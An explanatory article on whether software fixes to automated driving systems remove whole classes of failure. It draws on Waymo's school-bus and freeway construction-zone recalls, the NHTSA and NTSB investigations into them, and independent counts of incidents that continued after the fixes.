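# Learning from autonomous-vehicle incidents: does a software fix remove a type of failure for good?

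## What counts as a fix, and what counts as a failure class?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a vehicle, with no need for a human driver while the vehicle stays inside its operating domain. That domain is the set of roads, places, times, speeds and weather in which the operator lets it drive. Alphabet's Waymo and Amazon's Zoox carry passengers in such vehicles in American cities, as General Motors' Cruise did until 2023. Tesla mostly sells driver assistance, which steers and brakes while a human supervises and stays responsible. All of these companies have changed their cars' software after crashes or dangerous behaviour on the road. It is hard to tell from outside the company whether a change removed a whole type of failure or only the case that prompted it.

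Optimism about software fixes is about as old as the products. In October 2015, when a reporter asked what set Tesla's Autopilot apart from other carmakers' driver assistance, chief executive Elon Musk answered, "When one car learns something, they all learn it" (Fortune, 2015). The writer Brad Templeton made a stronger claim in *The paradox on robocar accidents*, soon after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. He argued that when a team discovers a mistake, it finds the cause and updates the software, and that particular mistake "will generally never happen again". A few lines later he qualified this, saying it would not be entirely true because software bugs have patterns too.

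Musk's claim is about whether a fix reaches every car, and Templeton's is about whether it lasts. Musk's is easy to believe because the cars in a fleet run copies of the same program, so a correction that works in one car should work in all of them once they have installed it. By contrast, a person who runs a stop sign and resolves to look harder next time improves only their own driving. For a fix to be permanent, it must also cover every situation in which the car could make the mistake, and keep working after every later change to the program.

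Early anecdotes blurred the difference between fixing a failure in particular places and removing that type of failure. Nextgov's *Tesla's Self-Driving Car Gets Smarter* (2015) relays the account of a Tesla owner whose car tended to follow exit ramps off the interstate. Over several days, the pull towards the exit shrank to a wiggle, and then to a hesitation so slight that the owner did not have to correct it. The owner found the speed of improvement remarkable, but could not tell from the driver's seat whether the car had become better at handling exit ramps in general, had better lane data for those particular exits, or was perhaps just driving in different light.

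Every car that installs a software release also gets its errors, whereas a bad batch of bolts weakens only some cars of a model. In December 2025 Waymo filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, because its cars could drive on past a stopped school bus. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and in the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of them had the defect.

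### How the software drives, and how it changes

An ADS repeats one cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings, and perception software turns the recordings into a list of objects, such as a cyclist on the left and a stop sign ahead. Prediction software estimates where each road user will go over the next few seconds. Planning software then picks a path and a speed. Many operators also load a detailed map of lanes, signs and signals into the car beforehand, so the system doesn't have to detect everything afresh. When the software cannot choose a plan, the car can request remote assistance from a person who answers questions or gives advice but does not drive the car.

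A mistake can start at any of these points, and engineers can fix it at a different one. For instance, they can make up for weak sign detection by adding signs to the map. Much of the perception and prediction software consists of neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of writing line by line. They usually correct these networks by retraining them with more examples, and they can't identify a single line of code that was wrong.

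Changes reach the cars in a release, a numbered version of the driving software. Engineers typically test it on recorded and simulated drives, then install it on part of the fleet before the rest, so that a new fault shows up in a few cars first. Waymo's release of 20 August 2025 was not broadly deployed across the fleet until mid-September, according to the company's report to NHTSA. A hotfix, a release outside the normal schedule, is faster. Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved one on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November. Between 5 and 17 November, the fleet ran a mixture of old and new software. An incident during such a period is evidence against the fix only if the car is known to have been running the new version.

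### One missed stop sign

In a hypothetical case, a driverless car crosses a junction in June without stopping because a street tree's leaves half cover the stop sign.

The *incident* is the single event, with its date and place. The *trigger* is the outside condition that set it off, here the leaves. The *mechanism* is the chain of causes inside the system, or between the system and people. Here, the cameras recorded a red shape with its corners missing, the perception network gave it a low score as a stop sign, the map had no sign at that corner, and the planning software treated the junction as if the car had priority. The *failure class* is every incident with the same dangerous behaviour, here driving through a stop sign, whatever the cause.

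Triggers and mechanisms do not correspond one to one. Snow, a parked van or a sticker could set off the same chain of causes as the leaves. A car could also run a clearly visible stop sign because the software assigned the sign to the side road, or because a remote assistant with a poor picture told the car to go ahead. All of these failures belong to the same class.

Whether a fix counts as removing a class of failure can depend on how broadly we choose to define the class. One good correction might stop a car from running stop signs covered by leaves, but a single correction is unlikely to stop it from ever entering a junction without the right of way, since that class also includes failures involving red lights, dead signals and police officers directing traffic. An operator that wants to announce a success has a reason to define the class narrowly, while a critic has a reason to define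 it broadly. If the class is defined by the car's behaviour, a bystander with a phone camera can at least check the result without access to the software.

The operator in the invented case has several fixes to choose from, and they remove quite different sets of future incidents.

| Fix | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Add that sign to the map | Missed stops at this junction from a covered sign, whatever covers it | Every unmapped hidden sign elsewhere |
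| Retrain the perception network on half-hidden signs | Many missed stops at hidden signs, in every city | Signs hidden in ways the training pictures did not include; missed stops with another mechanism |
| Slow down at every junction with poor sight lines | Many of the collisions that would follow a missed stop there | Most of the missed stops themselves |
| Stop serving the street | Every incident on that street | Every incident elsewhere, and the original problem once service resumes |

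The map entry is dependable but covers very little. Retraining covers much more, but it only makes a miss less likely and doesn't guarantee that the car will detect the next sign. Slowing down helps even if the engineers have misunderstood why the car missed the sign, because the car still arrives at the blind junction slowly enough to brake. However, it makes trips slower everywhere, and the car may still break the law at the sign.

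Closing the street leaves the software unchanged but cuts exposure, meaning how often the fleet meets the situation, to zero at that spot. Operators use such closures as an interim remedy while they prepare a better one. A closure looks like complete success in the incident record, so when a type of incident stops, there is reason to check whether the cars were still meeting the situation. Operators can also combine fixes, for example by closing the street today, mapping the sign this week, and retraining for the next release. If the missed stops then cease, an outsider cannot tell which measure worked.

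### What can happen after a fix

Suppose the operator retrains the network, installs the release and declares the matter closed. Several things can follow.

- **The class ends.** The cars go on meeting stop signs in all conditions and stop at them.
- **The mechanism ends, but another produces the same behaviour.** The network now recognises half-hidden signs, and a car runs one anyway because the planning software assigned it to the side road.
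- **A later release brings the fault back.** Months afterwards engineers retrain the network to read temporary roadwork signs, and its scores for leafy stop signs fall again.
- **The fix causes a different fault.** The network now scores any partial red shape highly, so a car brakes hard in moving traffic beside an advertisement.
- **Nobody can tell.** Autumn has come, the leaves are down, and the fleet has met four hidden signs since the update. It stopped at all four, but the old software might have done that too.

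These outcomes can overlap. The same retraining could end the missed stops and start the needless braking, and whether that is a good trade depends on which is more dangerous and how often each happens. A new incident of the same class after the operator declared the fix complete is a recurrence. It may have a new mechanism or, more simply, the fix may have only partly removed the old one. Engineers need to know which, but the difference doesn't matter to a person on the crossing.

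A regression is a fault that a new release introduces or brings back in behaviour that used to work. An operator that replays only the incident that prompted the fix can miss a regression, because the software may still handle that incident correctly. Finding regressions requires testing behaviour that nobody has complained about.

### Recalls and recall queries

In the United States, the public record of a fix is often a recall, a formal filing with NHTSA that declares a safety defect and its remedy. For driving software, a company may file the recall after every car already has the update, so no car has to go back to a garage.

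NHTSA (2016) stated in an enforcement bulletin that it treats software, including later updates, as motor vehicle equipment, so ordinary defect law applies to self-driving cars. If the root cause is unknown, the agency can establish a defect from the performance record alone, by showing a significant number of failures in normal operation. "Significant" here means more than trivial and need not be a large share of the vehicles. If the root cause is known, a defect exists even when the software has not yet failed on the road. The performance record roughly corresponds to a failure class, and the root cause to a mechanism. A recall filing that describes one root cause commits the manufacturer to removing that cause, but the public is likely to read it as a promise that the behaviour will stop.

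The federal regulation on these filings, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020), gives the manufacturer five working days from the determination that a defect is safety related. The first version must identify the manufacturer and the vehicles, explain how those vehicles differ from similar ones outside the recall, and describe the defect and its risk. Other items may follow once the manufacturer has confirmed them:

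- the number of vehicles, and the estimated percentage that actually have the defect
- a chronology of the events behind the determination, with field reports and warranty claims
- the programme for remedying the defect, and the dates for notifying owners.

When the manufacturer has new information, the regulation requires it to amend the list of vehicles, their number or the remedy programme, but not the description of the defect. The manufacturer must also describe the remedy, but does not have to provide test results showing that it works.

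The update came first and the recall second because the legal duty to file a recall arises from the defect, and a repair does not cancel it. In late September 2021, while NHTSA was investigating collisions, Tesla sent its cars an update that improved Autopilot's detection of flashing emergency lights in low light, but it filed no recall. NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla in October that a manufacturer must also file a recall notice when its over-the-air update mitigates an unreasonable safety risk. The agency posted the letter on its website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021). One of the letter's demands is a good test for any fix: Tesla had to assess, for each incident under investigation, what would have changed in the timing or outcome if the car had been running the update.

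Waymo finished installing its school-bus update on 17 November 2025, before its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December. The recall report is dated 10 December. Waymo owned every affected car and had already updated them all, so it had no owners to notify and no repairs left to make. The filing still put a description of the fault and the update's completion date on public record. Outsiders need that date to judge the remedy by later incidents, and a silent update would not have given it to them.

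When incidents continue after that date, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate or its scope wide enough. The agency works to complete one within eight months, according to NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*, though it has missed such targets. NHTSA also opens recall queries for conventional vehicles. In September 2024 Ford recalled Maverick pickups whose rear-view camera image could freeze in reverse, with a software update as the remedy. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a query after five owners complained of frozen images in trucks that had received the remedy and Ford reported related failures. Because that query came two years after the recall, the absence of a query soon after a recall is weak evidence that the remedy held.

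On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on Waymo's school-bus remedy because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the remedy's completion date. NHTSA set out to assess whether the remedy was adequate and to identify what caused the later incidents. Even if Waymo completely removed the mechanism described in its report, its cars could still be passing stopped school buses for some other reason.

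## Why did Waymo cars keep passing school buses after the fix?

When an American school bus stops to let children on or off, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm from its left side. Every state requires drivers to stop for it. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm. A media report about the incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the case, rated the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

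Waymo gave its explanation in December, in the report for recall 25E-084. The explanation is specific enough to check against the school districts' records, and it seems to account for only some of the incidents.

### The mechanism in the recall

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. If a car is standing where a city bus needs to pull out, for example, the car should get out of the way. In the recall report that NHTSA published, Waymo says that this feature was already in the software before the trouble started. The release of 20 August 2025 then changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and the combination went wrong in roughly this order:

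1. The car detected a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and slowed or stopped for it.
2. While the car yielded, the prediction software kept estimating what the bus and the other traffic were about to do.
3. With the new method, those estimates sometimes led the system to calculate that the car was in the way of the bus, or of some other priority vehicle.
4. The planning software ranked clearing the way above staying put, so the car drove on while the bus was still loading or unloading.

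Waymo doesn't explain what was wrong with the new predictions. Perhaps the software expected the bus to pull away sooner than it did, but that is a guess. A school bus stays stopped while its stop arm is out, so making room for it serves no purpose.

This is a regression, as defined earlier. The feature for priority vehicles had not caused the behaviour before, and the new prediction method may have been better in most other traffic. Engineers who tested either one without a stopped school bus would have had little reason to worry.

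The hotfix of 5 to 17 November changed the ranking in the last step so that a car would no longer put moving out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. This is a sensible place to intervene because it should work even when the prediction is wrong, but it helps only if the car has recognised the bus's signals. The same release contained "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe, so an outsider can't separate their effect from that of the main correction.

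### Comparing the recall with the districts' counts

Waymo dates the first known event with this mechanism to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. The Atlanta incident happened on the same day, though Waymo doesn't name the city where its event took place and says its own monitoring found it. In October its engineers traced the cause while analysing an increase in how often cars passed buses with the stop arm out. By the time of the recall, Waymo knew of 12 citations it considered related to the mechanism, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November.

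The best independent count comes from the Austin Independent School District, which put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 5 November 2025 Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district's reply of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 incidents since the school year began, or 1.5 a week. Five of them happened after Waymo's assurance. In one, a Waymo car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

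Some of the cars in those five incidents may still have been running the old software, which weakens the incidents as evidence against the fix. The dates do show that Waymo reassured the district on the first day of the rollout, twelve days before it finished.

The difference between 12 citations and 19 incidents is harder to explain. The two figures count slightly different things, since a camera can record an incident that never leads to a citation, and a citation can arrive late. But the district had sent Waymo its list of all 19 incidents almost three weeks before Waymo filed the recall, and Atlanta's schools had reported another six. Even if all 12 citations came from these two cities, that would leave 13 incidents that Waymo had not publicly tied to the mechanism described in the recall.

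The dates of the Atlanta incidents are the clearest evidence of a second mechanism. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* reported that the school system there counted six incidents from May to 11 November 2025. An incident in May came at least eleven weeks before the release that Waymo blamed, so that release can't have caused it. Waymo also said its engineers were looking into "increased rates" of cars passing buses with the arm out, which implies that some cars were already doing so before the increase. A few of the earlier passes may have been legal, since many states let oncoming traffic continue on the far side of a divided road, but it would be surprising if all of them were.

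Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper that its November updates dealt with cars that slowed or stopped and then continued. But Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recall's explanation "simply does not match up with the videos", because in many of them the car never visibly stopped or even slowed. In at least three of the Atlanta videos, the car crossed a double yellow line to get round the bus. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, said that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all.

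A video can't show what the software detected, and a small reduction in speed is easy to miss. Still, a car that doesn't slow for a bus has failed at an earlier step than the recall describes. The software may not have detected the lights, or may have detected them but wrongly determined whether the law applied on the car's side of the road. Correcting what the car does after yielding wouldn't help in either case.

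### What happened after 17 November

In its November letter the Austin district had also demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Stopping during those hours would have prevented almost all encounters with school buses in Austin, but Waymo would have lost about eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours. On 24 November, a week after the fix had reached every car, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, Tanya Topka (2025), asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall.

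Waymo refused to suspend service. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). When Waymo announced on 5 December that it would file the recall, it said it believed the software changes it had already made were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

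By then the Austin school district had issued Waymo a 20th citation. It then released its videos to the public on 1 December, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025).

In early December Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of the district's parking lot and some buses. He supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, Waymo brought two cars, and they tested for four hours. In a statement to The Independent (*Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, 2026), Waymo described the work as joint data collection on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would mainly help a car tell whether a bus's signals are on. In the failure Waymo had reported to NHTSA, however, the car had already yielded to the bus before making a bad decision. Waymo has not said publicly that its cars also had trouble recognizing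 the signals, but the test suggests it thought the problem worth investigating.

Waymo updated the software again a couple of weeks after the tests, according to School Transportation News, but the incidents continued. On 19 December, a camera in south Austin filmed a Waymo that slowed but did not stop for a stopped bus while an adult and a child crossed in front of the car. Two more incidents followed on 12 and 14 January 2026, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route. By mid-January, the district's total was 24.

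On 25 March another Waymo passed an Austin school bus while children were boarding. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot enforce its recommendations, added the incident to an investigation it had begun in January (Talk1370, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). In April the writer Jim Harris (2026) put the total number of Austin incidents at 25.

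The updates seem to have helped somewhat. Austin recorded 19 incidents in about thirteen weeks up to 20 November, and six in the twenty weeks after that. School holidays account for part of the drop, and the number of Waymo cars on the streets may have changed too. Waymo told The Independent that there had been "material improvement", which is a fair description of the district's numbers, but in November it had told the district that the updates would resolve the issue.

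### The remote assistant's answer on 12 January

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the best-documented of the later incidents, which involved a person. The report, dated 3 March, is preliminary, and the agency may still revise it.

At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped in the right lane to pick up students. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, so oncoming traffic had to stop as well. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms on its left side extended. A Waymo with nobody inside, heading east in the left through-lane, was the first vehicle to stop.

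While the Waymo waited, three passenger cars passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another passenger car then passed in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed it. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

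The 12 January incident was a recurrence, coming eight weeks after Waymo had completed the remedy, but its causes look quite different from those in the recall. Waymo had corrected the software so that it would not prioritize moving aside over waiting for a bus with active signals. On 12 January, the system was uncertain whether the signals were active, and a human gave it the wrong answer. The correction may have worked as intended without affecting what the car did next.

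The NTSB has not explained why the agent said no. The picture on the agent's screen may have been poor or badly timed, with the strobing lights caught between flashes, or the agent may have made a mistake. The NTSB also has not explained why the car could leave on the agent's answer alone while two stop arms were out in front of it. The car might have stayed where it was if its system had weighed that answer against its own cameras. The recall report does not mention retraining the agents, changing the picture they see or changing how much weight the car gives their answers, which would be three separate fixes. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause of this incident or of the similar ones in Austin.

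### The recall query

NHTSA's query into the remedy, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that the opening document says "a majority" of incidents came after the remedy date. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) says the document gives no total, and quotes the agency as having identified "a large number of reported incidents".

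That majority can't come from the two school districts' published counts alone. At least 14 of Austin's 25 incidents happened before Waymo's letter of 5 November, and all six incidents that Atlanta had reported by the time Waymo filed the recall happened before the remedy was complete. So NHTSA must be including later incidents that aren't in those counts, perhaps from other cities.

In December, NHTSA sent Waymo a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which covered the whole country and defined the behaviour much more broadly than the recall did. It included passing a bus at any time while its stop arm was extended, or while the bus was just starting or finishing a stop, whether or not the car had first yielded and whatever the cause. NHTSA was asking about something close to the whole class of failure, not just the mechanism described in the recall.

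Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the fix, often enough for the regulator to reopen a matter that Waymo had described as remedied. Most of the incidents came after the fix, but it may still have helped. The period since November 2025 is longer than the few months between the August release and the fix, and Waymo's cars may have met more school buses in it.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, particularly for Austin, where the district has a camera on every bus and good reason to check for violations. But the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also undercount incidents in places without cameras. The 22 September event, which Waymo dates as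 the first of its kind, produced no citation, and the company knows about it only because its own monitoring detected it. It would be more useful to know how many times Waymo's cars have passed a stopped bus since March, cited or not, and out of how many encounters.

### Better or worse than human drivers?

Waymo has compared its cars with human drivers throughout the affair. When it announced the recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to KSAT that the November updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). In January he told an Austin station that the cars safely handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" and that none of the incidents had involved a collision (Education Week, 2026).

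Peña gave no rate of illegal passes in either statement. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board reviewed figures on how often human drivers pass buses, so the company has made some comparison, but the recall report doesn't include it. Alongside these claims, Waymo said its cars have twelve times fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than human drivers, but that statistic doesn't count cases where a car passes a stopped bus and hits nobody.

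Koopman estimated from public figures that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers. Harris used different figures and estimated 65 times worse.

| | Koopman | Harris |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo incidents in Austin | 24 | 25 |
| Waymo cars in Austin | 200 | just over 100 |
| Incidents per Waymo car | 12 per cent | about 1 in 4 |
| Human population compared | about 700,000 residents | 2.1 million vehicles |
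| Human rate | about 1 per cent | 1 in 263 vehicles |
| Ratio | about 12, stated as "perhaps 10x" | 65 |

The incident counts are nearly the same. The results differ mainly because the writers had different estimates of how many Waymo cars were in Austin and included different amounts of the surrounding region.

Both estimates also share the weakness of counting incidents per vehicle, even though a robotaxi works most of the day and a private car spends most of it parked. Koopman's figures would make the two rates equal if each Waymo met twelve times as many stopped school buses as the average Austin driver, but twelve is probably too high. NHTSA's figures of two million miles a week and about 2,000 vehicles imply 1,000 miles a week for each car, perhaps four or five times what a typical American car covers. Adjusting for distance alone would leave Waymo two or three times worse than people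 instead of ten. That is still far from "better than human drivers", but the remaining gap is small enough that differences in routes and hours could close it or widen it again. Waymo could settle the question by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encounter.

Koopman also thinks that human drivers learn better. The district's police told reporters that about 98 per cent of the drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo kept offending. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because it treats a fleet of 200 cars as a single driver, while the earlier calculation treated each car as a separate driver. But the company had said in effect that one update could correct the whole fleet as if it were a single driver, so it is reasonable to ask whether the correction worked.

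Waymo's record can be judged against average drivers or careful ones. A 2025 survey cited by School Bus Fleet put illegal passes in the United States at about 39.3 million a year, and people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Koopman sets a stricter standard than the average driver. He wants a robotaxi to behave, in each specific situation, at least as safely as a careful and competent human, who would stop for a school bus with its arm out. By that standard, Waymo would fall short even if its rate of illegal passes were lower than the public's.

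### Koopman's question

Soon after the NTSB began its investigation, Koopman asked in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* how anyone can be confident that a problem is fixed the next time an operator says "it's fixed". He counted two failed fixes, the November update and the December recall. These were the same fix, since the recall only put the November software on record. Two is still about right, though, if one counts the update that followed the tests in the district's parking lot.

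He also argued that if the cars had been passing school buses all along, Waymo either didn't know or didn't act until the videos appeared. If the behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, he argued, the company's testing had let a dangerous change through, and the millions of miles driven by earlier versions were a poor guide to the current one. The record suggests both explanations are partly true. The recall describes a fault introduced in the August release, but Atlanta reported an incident in May.

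Koopman advised Waymo to put stopped school buses outside its cars' operating domain until it could prove to the districts that it had solved the problem. Short of suspending service, he suggested, the cars could avoid scheduled bus stops at pick-up times, carry safety drivers near them, or treat every stopped school bus as if it were loading, whatever its lights appeared to show. Waymo could adopt the last rule without knowing why a car misreads the lights. Under that rule, the car on East Oltorf Street would not have needed to ask remote staff in Michigan about the signals. However, cars would also wait behind empty parked buses.

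Koopman thought districts would be justified in wanting to watch the tests of the next fix themselves. He also asked whether they should fit cameras to their buses before robotaxis arrive. Austin could contradict Waymo's assurance of 5 November within about two weeks because its buses already had cameras. In Atlanta, he said, the reports depended on somebody happening to see the car.

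## Why did Waymo cars return to closed freeway lanes and flooded roads?

Waymo refused to suspend service around Austin's school buses while it worked on that problem. But after failures on freeways and in heavy rain, it several times in 2026 kept its cars away from the conditions in which they had just gone wrong. An operator can impose such a restriction within hours, without first identifying the fault. However, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes again after a restriction and a software update, and they very probably drove into floodwater again while a restriction was still in force.

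### Past the signs in Phoenix, between the cones in the Bay Area

Waymo opened freeways to its robotaxis in November 2025, first in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeways are simpler than city streets in most respects, but road crews regularly close a ramp or some lanes. The crews mark the closure with signs and cones, and may work on foot a few metres from fast traffic.

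On 11 April 2026 a Waymo in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a construction zone. Five more Phoenix cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo described these events in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Crews had planned the roadworks in advance, so in principle Waymo could have known about them. Its Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including better awareness of freeway closures.

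On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked off an adjacent closed lane and entered freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami.

Elliot Slade was riding from San Mateo to San Francisco with his fiancée in May when their Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone with police chasing it. "There were construction signs," he told CBS San Francisco, and he remembered lights, police in the distance and the car speeding up (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. The closure was obvious to a passenger in the back seat, but Slade's account can't show what the software detected.

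Waymo gave two causes in the filing. Its software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could give too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards". For example, a car might be driving beside a row of cones, with an empty closed lane beyond them, when a lorry drifts towards it from the other side. If the planning software gives avoiding the lorry priority over staying out of the closed lane, the car will go between the cones even though it has recognised the construction zone. If the perception software has missed the zone, the planning software has no reason to avoid the empty lane, and the car may drift into it even when there is no lorry.

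Failing to detect the zone and giving it too low a priority are the same type of failure, because the car ends up in the closed lane either way. But fixing one fault wouldn't fix the other. The priority fault resembles the one in Waymo's school-bus recall, in which cars prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped.

Waymo wrote that the six Phoenix cars did not recognise the closure signs. For the seven Bay Area cars, it joined the two causes with "and/or", so an outsider can't tell how many cars had each problem.

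The thirteen entries happened on three days. Cars that run the same software and meet the same closure are likely to make the same mistake, so the thirteen entries may have involved only a few construction zones. Waymo hasn't published the times of the seven entries on 18 May, but if the cars went in one after another, the first could have served as a warning to the rest.

### What the June update changed

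Waymo's Safety Board looked at the problem on 1 June, asked for more information and decided on a recall on 8 June. The recall covered all 3,871 vehicles that had the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and could use freeways without a driver.

NHTSA has published two versions of the filing. In the 17 June version, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without giving details. NHTSA's letter of the same day, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), listed the remedy as under development and the freeway restriction as the interim measure. In the 2 July version, which NHTSA published under the same number, Waymo described what it had changed and kept the same description of the defect.

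| Change in the July version | When it should help | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of freeway construction zones | The old software would have missed the zone | Zones that the new software also misses |
| Construction zones rank higher against other freeway hazards | The car has recognised the zone but is avoiding something else | Zones the car has not recognised |
| Lower speed when the car detects that it may be in a zone | The car has already entered | The entry itself, and cars that detect nothing wrong |
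| Better response to emergency vehicles when the car detects that it may be in a zone | Police are trying to stop or divert the car there | Emergency vehicles on the rest of the freeway |
| Operational changes for planned construction zones | Waymo knows about the closure beforehand | Closures that are unplanned, or that Waymo has not heard about |
| More remote assistance for cars inside a zone | A car needs help getting out | The entry itself |

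This remedy is more thorough than the one for school buses. It addresses both mechanisms Waymo had identified and adds measures for when a car enters a zone anyway. The slower speed is especially sensible because a car that makes a mistake near road workers does less harm at 20 mph than at 60.

But the new ranking, the lower speed and the better response to emergency vehicles all depend on the car detecting that it is near a construction zone or may be inside one. If it detects neither, these three measures have no effect, and Waymo has to rely on knowing about the closure in advance or on somebody noticing that the car is in the wrong place.

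Sources differ by about a month on when the cars returned to freeways. Waymo wrote in the July version that it began installing the update on 16 June, began to resume freeway operations on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. A news report, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), puts the return in late July. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a repost that deserves some caution, gives 29 July for the first city, Phoenix.

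Both dates could be right if Waymo's cars drove on freeways for a month without paying passengers. In other statements, the company distinguishes between commercial freeway rides and freeway testing. The filing is the better source for when the software returned to freeways in some form, and the news reports are probably better for when public rides resumed.

### Eleven more entries

Waymo's cars then entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026. Waymo tightened its operating domain on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November. These counts come from the documents for a new recall, 26E-086, as summarised in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the eleven incidents.

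Outdated software can't explain the new entries into closed freeway lanes, because every car had received the freeway remedy three months before the first of them. It might explain some of the early incidents after the school-bus update. The tighter limits of 6 November did not exclude the lanes that three cars entered three days later.

In the best-known of the new incidents, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Jonathan Groveman, a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), dated the incident to 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), published on 17 November, places it "last week", which would mean 9 November or later. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed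 freeway lanes* adds that the cars entered on separate occasions.

The recall documents are consistent with either Groveman's date or KQED's timing for the Burlingame incident. If Groveman is right, the Burlingame entries are among the eight up to 6 November, and the three on 9 November are separate. If KQED is right, the Burlingame entries are the three on 9 November. Groveman's date seems more likely because it is exact, but it would be odd for the DMV to act on 11 November and cite three cars from the week before without mentioning three from two days earlier. Either way, there were eleven entries in total, and the last three came after Waymo had tightened its limits.

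It is hard to say whether the June update helped. Waymo listed thirteen entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and eleven in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The rate per construction zone may still have fallen a good deal, because Waymo had more cars by the autumn and had added freeway service in Austin in September, but the company hasn't published how many construction zones its cars pass. Waymo also referred to "other events" in the June filing without counting them.

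It is also unclear why Waymo listed no entries into closed lanes between the return to freeways and 1 October. That gap is about fourteen weeks if the cars returned on the date in the filing, or nine if they returned on the date in the news. The update may have worked until a later release undid part of it (a regression). The cars may also have met fewer difficult closures in those months, or Waymo may have started its count on 1 October. The public record doesn't favour any of these explanations.

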